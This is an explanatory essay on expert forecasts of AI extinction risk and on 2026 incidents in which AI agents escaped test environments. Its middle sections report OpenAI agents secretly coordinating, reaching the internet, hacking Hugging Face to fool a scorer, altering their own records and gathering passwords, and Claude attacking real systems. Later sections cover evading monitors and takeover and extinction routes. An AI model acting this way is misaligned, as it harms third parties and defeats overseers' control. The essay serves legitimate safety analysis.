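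The two findings are compatible. A researcher who sees a 10% chance of extinction in the next century, but is certain that AI-made lies are already damaging elections, might reasonably write "misinformation" when asked for their top worry. If the two samples held similar opinions, more than four in ten AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment but named a different top worry. In The Argument's poll, far more American voters also believed in the danger than ranked it highly.

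The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities. When they rated eleven possible problems, 86% said that false information such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh by the share who said it deserved extreme concern.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the UCL team, answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because the team asked only for people's greatest worry. The 3.4% also leaves out closely related answers. Alignment and control came up in 4.0% of answers, and people losing their agency to AI in 1.0%. Adding these gives at most 8.4%, since one answer could fall into several categories. That is still a small minority, and it is good evidence that lab staff like Marks, who wrote that AI developers believe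 their technology could cause extinction, do not represent the wider field's priorities.

More than three quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so most were outside the frontier labs. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or 4.3%. AI Impacts had a considerably higher response rate, but most of the people it contacted did not respond either.

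About 5% of the researchers who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who did not think so were much more likely to worry about hype.

### Tools and agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning to find the beliefs behind the disagreement. Their opinions tended to cluster into two views. People who saw future AI as a controllable tool thought it would have no goals of its own, that someone could always switch it off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

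The two camps agreed on more than this suggests. Some 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% called such risks generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, as someone could if they thought the danger was real but the headlines exaggerated it.

About 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the term for the idea behind Hinton's 2023 argument about AI seeking control. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research.

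The evidence that learning about AI risk makes people more worried is weak. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field also ran a better test, giving participants one of four texts at random, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article. Opinions barely changed, and the warnings did not clearly change them more than the news article did. Only 87 people took part in this test, so it could have missed a modest effect, and it did not measure the effect of months of study.

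### The forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and superforecasters debated the greatest dangers to humanity. Participants forecast extinction alone, not extinction combined with disempowerment.

Grace and colleagues list the median probabilities that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The 88 superforecasters gave 0.38%, AI experts 3%, specialists in nuclear and biological risks 2%, and general experts on existential risk 4.75%. The AI experts' figure is about eight times the superforecasters', but it is imprecise because the sample of AI experts was small. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.49% to 10%, compared with 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters.

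Hubinger gave a higher probability to the next ten years than any of these groups' medians for the rest of the century.

Forecasters' estimates for rare events can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a related experiment, the institute's researchers gave some college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". These graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered in the usual way. Grace doubts that AI researchers make the same mistake, because someone who thinks the risk is 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. That seems right for people used to working with probabilities, but nobody has run the experiment on them.

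### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute was puzzled that careful people in the tournament had heard each other's arguments and still disagreed. In April and May 2023 it tried again with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI, a project it describes in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community.

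The participants read, forecast and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the typical worried participant spent 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of what followed.

The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The worried group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants said they had changed their minds for reasons other than the arguments.

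The institute also asked them to find "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change people's estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their estimates. Even so, the institute calculated that one of the top questions would on average close only about 5% of the gap. Asking the same 22 people again would be useful now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test environment.

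The worried participants and the sceptics both gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would remain to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

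The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. The sceptics mostly expected any disaster to come much later.

The groups also started from different precedents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals. One reader who commented on the project thought the result hurt the worried side's case, because a complicated argument that doesn't persuade smart people with good forecasting records is probably not good enough. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with the past needs a longer argument than someone who expects things to continue. Both points are fair, though the second only explains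 why the worried side's argument is long and isn't evidence that it is true.

### Who gets asked

The institute chose those 22 people because they disagreed, so neither group's median represents a profession. Other samples are skewed toward worried people less deliberately. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University answered a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who attend an event about AI and existential risk are presumably more worried than those who don't.

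In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median estimate of 25%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and expected most of the danger to be permanent disempowerment.

| Who answered | Event | Period | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 sceptics after eight weeks | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 0.12% |
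| 88 superforecasters | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% |
| 655 published AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 100 years | 5% |
| 11 worried specialists after eight weeks | Existential catastrophe | By 2100 | 20% |
| 59 people at the safety summit | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 40–60% |

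The estimates concern different events, but the differences are too small to explain a range of more than 300-fold. The estimates rise with people's prior interest in the danger, not with their knowledge of AI, since the Harvard audience's estimate was ten times that of the published researchers. This could be because studying the arguments makes people worried or because worried people choose to study them. Field's short texts and the institute's eight weeks of debate both changed people's views very little, which suggests that the second explanation accounts for more of the gap.

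Hubinger, who works on safety, gave an estimate that would have been typical at the February summit but high in any of the broader samples.

### The newest forecasts

The institute now runs a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, shortly before the summer's break-ins, it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. That would be over 800 million people, but it is still far short of extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios:

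| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Each expert's probability of extinction should be no higher than these figures and is probably well below them. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a disaster that most people would survive at 5% by 2050. Hubinger put the chance of everyone dying by 2036 at more than twice that.

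A single forecast would require knowing how likely each scenario is. For the panel's first report, in 2025, the experts estimated that 23% of the panel would later say the rapid scenario best matched reality. The report originally presented this figure as the chance of rapid progress, but someone sure that progress will be slow could still expect 23% of their colleagues to disagree. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained, according to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

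Superforecasters think AI will probably cause serious harm, but they doubt that the harm will go as far as extinction. They gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Experts gave 62% and the public 35%.

### How well they have predicted AI

The same forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up to the 2022 tournament found in September 2025 that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI later achieved. The specialists had also expected slower progress than occurred.

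In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had been the least accurate. AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had expected slightly faster progress. People inside the labs therefore have a better record on the speed of AI progress than the forecasters who doubt them.

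Some of the AI Impacts respondents' forecasts were far off. In 2023 they estimated that it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI helped to prove one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, about 24 years earlier than that estimate.

Researchers have not always erred in the same direction. AI Impacts had asked about 18 of its milestones in 2016, and researchers gave later dates for 15 of them in later rounds. Their forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In 2023 the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but it did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116, even though occupations are made of tasks.

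Anyone whose low estimate of extinction depended on slow progress should now raise it. The 2026 panel offers a rough guide to how much, since the experts' figure for 2100 was five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% by five gives about 2%, still well below Hubinger's figure. The 2023 sceptics might raise their estimates less, since they already expected powerful AI this century. Their low estimates depended more on how hard it is to kill everyone and how well society would respond, and progress in mathematics doesn't test either.

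## The evidence that AI could escape human control

The question of whether AI would kill everyone arises only if AI becomes far more capable, fairly soon, and people cannot keep it under control. In 2024 researchers supported both claims mostly with theory and extrapolation. By the end of 2026 they could point to real break-ins, though they disagreed about what had caused them.

### What researchers could show in 2024

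On 17 May 2024, the day of Leike's thread, the British government published the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which Bengio chaired and 75 experts contributed to. The experts broadly agreed that the AI of the time could not escape human control, but disagreed about later systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it improbable but bad enough to deserve attention. They also disagreed about whether progress would be slow or extremely fast, and whether bigger versions of existing models would be enough to sustain it.

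Three days later, Bengio, Hinton and 23 co-authors published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in the journal Science. They wrote that AI able to outperform people in many critical areas might arrive within that decade or the next, and that companies were already trying to build systems that act on their own. They warned that people could irreversibly lose control of AI, and that this could end in human extinction. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and wanted companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it.

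This policy article reported no new experiments. It argued that progress would be rapid mainly because investment and computing power were increasing quickly, which is decent evidence for the next few years but weak evidence about where progress stops. To show that control was lacking, it listed unsolved problems. One item on the list, the prediction that more capable systems would get better at exploiting weaknesses in oversight and testing, has held up well.

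The best-known evidence on the other side came that August, when the University of Bath publicised a study under the headline that AI posed no existential threat to humanity. Researchers at Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt had examined "emergent abilities", skills that seem to appear in large language models without anyone having trained for them. If skills can appear unpredictably, a dangerous one might too. After more than 1,000 experiments, the team concluded that the supposed new abilities came from a mixture of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning (picking up a task from examples in the prompt). They found that models could follow instructions but did not acquire new skills by themselves.

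The headline went well beyond the study's results. Iryna Gurevych, who led the Darmstadt team, said the results did not mean that AI was no threat at all. The largest models in the study were from the GPT-3 family, which was already old, and none was an agent working for days with tools and a network connection.

The bigger problem is that dangerous behaviour may not require a skill that comes from nowhere, because a skill with an ordinary origin in training can still appear where its developers did not expect it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked them to hack things, but nobody had asked them to hack that company. The agents also cooperated without permission, and OpenAI believes this habit carried over from training models to work in teams on other tasks. That explanation resembles the Bath and Darmstadt one.

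### How soon is "soon"?

As late as July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* argued that companies were not close to building AI that could threaten people, and that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could do AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. It cited a survey by the main American association for AI research, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up existing approaches was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

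The remark about technicians held true for about a year. Fortune reported that by September 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing research tasks that took them several hours, though often with human help. The survey answer is harder to judge because the newest systems combine scale with other methods, so a researcher who said "unlikely" could claim to have been right. But the past year's progress suggests that anyone who took that answer to mean powerful AI was a long way off was wrong.

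Brookings called misalignment "a major unsolved problem" and said there was plenty of time to work on it. This position is coherent, but it depends entirely on having enough time.

Few critics still deny that AI will be able to do a great deal of skilled work, but they doubt that it will go on to reach superintelligence within a few years. That disagreement is mostly about recursive self-improvement.

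### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence about control comes from a test OpenAI ran in July 2026 to measure how well several of its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company used fewer safeguards than it puts on its public products, and it meant each agent to work alone with no internet access. But the agents found a way to leave messages for each other, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network. Agents running an unreleased research model did most of this.

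Many of the agents had tasks they could not do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Instead of giving up, the agents usually looked for ways to cheat, and some went further when the model was set to think harder.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

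The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer for their tasks worked. They had found the answers within hours, but they had read a paper about the test, and their messages show that they expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers. Most of their later effort went into fooling that check. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Cotra compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then hunt for the surveillance footage that might expose them.

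Hinton had argued in 2023 that an AI with almost any goal would seek more control to help achieve it. The July incident is a small example. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group, even though their goal, a better test score, was harmless.

Other details are less alarming. Some agents came across the group, wrote that its activity was clearly unethical, and left. Agents altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. The changes were small, and the agents' reasoning was always about tricking the scorer, never about tricking people. The agents were also badly organised at times and got in each other's way.

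The investigators had six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. There was far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it, including one that had taken part in the hack. They don't think it misled them, but Cotra said there is no way to confirm that. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they flagged any important removals. These limitations make detailed claims about what the agents were "trying" to do less certain, but they cast little doubt on the main facts, which OpenAI and Hugging Face have both acknowledged.

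### Anthropic's incidents, and the one in Britain

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected. Claude therefore treated real companies as part of the exercise. Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real.

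In September Anthropic withdrew much of its July account, after finding a fourth incident, from January, and studying the first three more closely. The company wrote that the account had relied too heavily on Claude's own statements about what the model took to be real.

In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. Its written reasoning repeatedly included the idea that everything was simulated. Anthropic's researchers tested this by restarting the run from particular points with edited evidence. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model's reasoning mentioned possible harm more often, but the model mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, given the same evidence without the earlier part of the run, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

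Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, which is familiar from people who have already decided what they want to do. The company also identifies recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a narrow task even when that could cause harm. The newest model's encouraging behaviour turned out to be partly luck, since it kept attacking in most reruns.

Anthropic then simulated the situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do so on the real internet. It may also be too low. Anthropic says it is cautious about generalising, and admits that its tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious.

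The Claude case differed from the OpenAI case in important ways. Each Claude instance worked alone and stuck to the exercise it had been given. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the task. It later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing similar or worse.

The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models in Britain, reported on 4 August that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cybersecurity tests. This case matters because the model's internet access was intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the institute had granted it and that the model was Mythos 5. The institute paused its riskiest tests, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter access and live monitoring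 that allowed most testing to resume around the start of October.

### Bad models or bad locks?

Security specialists were the calmest group in September. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall quotes Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, who said that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". Dinaburg would not predict the future, and he acknowledged that alignment looked much harder than his own work. But he argued that if agents are touching systems they shouldn't, better security is a more attainable place to start than alignment.

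Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring. Existing defences were developed to stop human attackers, who need sleep. Aggarwal thought 10,000 AI agents working together would eventually find a way in.

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling AI agents "misaligned" or "rogue". They say OpenAI's managers chose the goals and the safeguards, and that the results were conventional failures for which a company can be held responsible. They argue that investigators who begin by asking why the model misbehaved help the company present the breach as something new that nobody could have foreseen. This matters now because a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are looking into the case.

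The timeline reflects badly on OpenAI. One of its teams saw an agent with forbidden internet access on 26 May. In late June a security alert led back to the agents' activity, but staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI found a serious compromise on 5 July, made partial repairs and resumed two days later. The last copy of a model involved was still running on 29 July, 64 days after the team first saw the forbidden access.

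Nguyen and colleagues wrongly list the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under the alert of 27 June, which makes it look as though OpenAI saw an enormous conspiracy and ignored it. Wijk and colleagues counted those messages in July, after OpenAI had restarted the test. The June decision was still a bad one, but staff had much less evidence at the time.

OpenAI's own findings strongly support the security explanation. The company says the monitoring system it had by late August would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround its public products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Neither protection was in place during the test. The monitoring result probably makes the system look better than it is, since OpenAI was looking for an attack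 it already understood, but the hundredfold reduction is so large that the effect would still be substantial even if the estimate were well off.

Yet both companies moved towards the alignment explanation as they learned more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. By the end of August, Anthropic was blaming "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

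The motive here is hard to infer. Nguyen and colleagues would say that blaming the model lets managers avoid responsibility, but a company that sells AI agents also has good reason not to announce that its agents are reckless.

The two explanations are compatible. The agents looked for gaps in their isolation, and the isolation was weak; OpenAI built both the agents and the test environment. Nguyen and colleagues are right that the agents' reasoning is mostly a distraction when deciding who should be liable, but it is central to predicting what will happen with later models. If the agents had reported that their tasks were impossible, the weak isolation would have done no harm. When agents do look for gaps, the isolation has to hold every time, against models that improve every few months. Cotra called relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle" for this reason.

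Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. This is true in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI eventually stopped them. But OpenAI had closed off what it knew about on 5 July, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet and communicating with each other. That is uncomfortable, even though the episode was a poor test of human control because the people doing the repairs did not know that the agents were cooperating.

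### Watching the reasoning

If neither alignment nor isolation is reliable, developers can still watch what agents do and stop them in time. Much of this monitoring depends on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. There is far too much of it for people to read, so companies use other AI models to read it. Most of what anyone knows about the July incidents also comes from that text.

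On 2 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this method is getting weaker. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by its researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that new models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. It also reports that when the institute told models to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

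These results measure ability. The institute had told the models to escape, so the results do not show that a model would choose to hide something. But monitoring exists in case developers are wrong about what a model would choose. The institute says that "alignment is not solved" and that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Anthropic found a different weakness when it tested one of its new monitors on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor missed the attack because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated.

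Cotra, writing in a personal capacity for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a guess, and further incidents have already come to light. However, the monitoring results make it more plausible that a later model could do something similar with less of it visible.

### Would AI research run away?

So far, this evidence is about systems that people can switch off once they notice a problem. Hubinger and Christiano are worried about far more capable systems, and the fear is that AI could reach that level by improving itself.

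Jakub Pachocki's warning is the most direct, because he runs OpenAI's research. *An Alien Mind* opens with a night in mid-2023 when early results on reasoning models convinced him that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. He now has a "strong expectation" that the current speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, based on internal results that nobody outside the company can check. OpenAI's forum reproduces that passage in *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*. He expects AI systems to advance over the next few years by jumps at least as large as the recent ones, and to drive more of their own development.

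In the scenario Christiano warns about, fully automated research would compress the nearly ten years of algorithmic progress since the Transformer into six months, about 18 times the average pace of those years.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks AI will not enter a runaway loop of self-improvement. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he accepts that AI already helps to build better AI and that engineering and basic model research are being automated. But a runaway loop also requires each generation to produce a bigger improvement than the last, without losing efficiency. Lambert expects friction to prevent this, so that progress looks "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He gives three reasons.

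- Agents are good at improving one measurable thing, such as a model's score on a single test. The best researchers juggle many goals at once, and a model with better scores is not always a more useful one.
- Extra agents bring diminishing returns. They are copies of similar models and tend to have similar ideas, while a few people's intuition and the time it takes to run experiments hold everything up.
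- People still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing. Lambert considers this a minor brake on speed, but thinks it makes a fully independent AI research programme unlikely.

His argument about extra agents rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design. If a fraction p of the work can be shared among n workers and the rest cannot, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

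If agents could take over 90% of AI research, ten agents would make it about 5 times faster and a hundred would make it about 9 times faster. Even ten thousand would make it slightly less than 10 times faster, because the remaining 10% limits the speedup.

By the same formula, the 18-fold speed-up Christiano needs is possible only if the part that AI cannot accelerate is less than about 5.5% of the work. He assumes that AI can do all of the humans' work, but experiments would still take time to run. The two therefore disagree mainly about whether AI can speed up that remaining part of the research. OpenAI's figures suggest that it had not done so by September, since researchers handed over very little high-level planning.

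The Hugging Face agents offer some unplanned evidence on whether large numbers of agents can work together. Lambert doubted that anyone could get 10,000 agents to work on one problem. In July, about 1,200 organised themselves within days, divided up the work, and reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability would have missed even if it had run for a long time. They also duplicated effort, came into conflict over shared resources and pursued a pointless goal. They coordinated better than Lambert's argument would suggest, but much less well than a well-run laboratory would.

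Part of the disagreement is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. Two METR researchers (2026) point out that some people use the term for any feedback from better models to further improvement, while others reserve it for growth that speeds up without limit or needs no people. Lambert agrees that the first, weaker kind is already happening.

The researchers prefer to ask how strong the feedback is. In a simplified example, each doubling of AI's ability makes research twice as fast, but the next doubling takes 1.5 times as much work, so each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the next takes nine months, and in theory an unlimited number fit into four years. If research instead gets 1.5 times faster and the work doubles, the second doubling takes 16 months, the third takes about 21, and progress keeps slowing down. Fairly small changes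 in these two quantities can therefore determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. METR's researchers say the most uncertain part of the calculation is the extent to which better models speed up the discovery of better algorithms.

They considered the likely constraints, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, and did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. They concluded that nobody can rule out a long and rapid acceleration. This is weaker than Pachocki's expectation, but it counts against treating Lambert's frictions as established. Lambert has shown why the loop might weaken with each cycle, but not that it must weaken enough to prevent such an acceleration.

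Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, call AI self-improvement "fraught with danger" and think it may take time to achieve fully. They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people instead. Companies may not find that attractive if they believe their rivals are automating everything.

### The international verdict

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, again chaired by Bengio, came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face breach. As Axios summarises it, today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Axios lists what AI would have to get much better at first, and the summer's incidents bear on every item:

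| Ability | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Planning over long periods without help | OpenAI's agents kept joint projects going for days. Claude's runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. |
| Hiding its actions | OpenAI's agents altered small parts of some records to fool a scorer. Anthropic found no concealment by Claude. |
| Evading oversight | OpenAI did not connect its agents to the breach until 20 July, but its reasoning monitors were not running on the test. |
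| Getting into real systems | Agents from both companies did this. |
| Resisting shutdown | OpenAI describes no attempt in its account. |

The verdict on current systems still holds, at least for the models involved. Under the 2026 edition's definition, control is lost only if regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible, and OpenAI regained it within days of understanding what was happening. It is less clear whether the week of 8 July counts as loss of control under the European Union's looser definition, which depends on whether people can reliably direct or shut down a model.

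The report leaves open whether later systems could escape human control. It noted that AI was improving at some of the relevant abilities, and that models had become better at telling a test from real use, which makes reassuring test results weaker evidence. Experts still disagreed widely about how likely loss of control is, much as they had in May 2024. The answer depends mostly on how quickly abilities grow compared with the means of checking them. If Lambert is right about friction, developers will have several years to learn from failures like July's while systems are only moderately better than today's, whereas on Christiano's account they might have six months.

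## Whether loss of control would kill everyone

An AI that nobody could switch off might kill everyone. It might instead kill most people, or take power permanently and leave everyone alive but with no say in their future. Christiano warned only that "most people could die", although Semafor quoted him under a headline about human extinction.

Even people who take the danger very seriously see a large difference between losing control to AI and everyone dying. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, gives estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI seized effectively all power, he expects that about half of the people now living would die, on average, and he puts the chance that everyone would die at 25%. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject.

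If Greenblatt is right that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction, Hubinger's estimate of a "more than 10%" chance of extinction within a decade implies a more than 40% chance of a takeover in that decade. The implied chance would be even higher because Greenblatt's 25% includes any extinction that a takeover causes within 300 years.

### The RAND study

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, deals only with this last step. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that his team, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, were all sceptical at the outset and tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could show AI to be an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate damage to the climate, which people often call existential dangers. For each, they worked out what an AI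 would need to do to kill everyone, not just cause society to collapse.

People are numerous, spread across the planet and good at adapting, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an attacker would therefore have to kill even those last few thousand.

The team considered three ways AI might bring about a nuclear war. A government could give AI a part in launch decisions, AI could deceive leaders with false information or signals, or it could take control of the weapons itself. But Vermeer expects some people to survive even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads went off. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and they would produce less ash than the dinosaurs faced. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as finding "no plausible way"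 for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

The team found engineered disease harder to dismiss. They thought nearly complete lethality was probably achievable, but that communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening, so the AI would have to find and kill them some other way. By then the AI would also have lost the people who run power stations and data centres, and the team wrote that the infrastructure AI depends on today would "almost certainly shut down". They could not determine whether this scenario was a likely extinction risk, and concluded, "we cannot rule out the possibility".

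Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, since people could move, if necessary to the poles. However, industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does, and enough of them would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of its hypothesis. It could not see why AI would matter, because somebody would still have to produce the gases on an enormous scale and hide this from the rest of the world.

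In all three scenarios, the AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that do the damage
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped
- the ability to keep going without human maintainers

Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, but that someone could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps by accident. A person could also supply the objective. Axios lists loss of control and people turning powerful AI into a weapon as the two broad paths that experts worry about.

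The team left two further possibilities open. An attacker could combine methods, so that no single one had to be nearly perfect. Survivors of the attack would also be much more vulnerable to later disasters, including natural ones, so extinction might follow even if the attack left a viable population.

"Very hard" is a fair summary, but the study is less reassuring than that suggests. Three sceptics examined three routes to extinction and could reject only the nuclear one.

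*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such dangers, mainly objects that the RAND team should have first asked how an AI could take control, rather than how it could kill everyone. Conquerors rarely kill everyone to take over. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. Once an AI was in control, the Observatory argues, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. The group also saw no reason for a superintelligence to limit itself to the three methods RAND chose.

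The Observatory is right that taking power is much easier than killing everyone. Its example also shows that the two are separate outcomes, because what happens after a takeover depends on what the new rulers want. The Nazis went on to murder about three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, while most other people there survived the occupation.

### Death as a side effect

RAND's team concluded that extinction would not be plausible unless someone was deliberately seeking it. The best-known argument for extinction does without that condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, make it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold, in the summary by Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, that losing control is the default result of building superhuman AI. From there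 to extinction, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, so a superintelligence will probably have aims that leave them out.
2. Almost any ambitious aim is easier to achieve with more energy and raw material.
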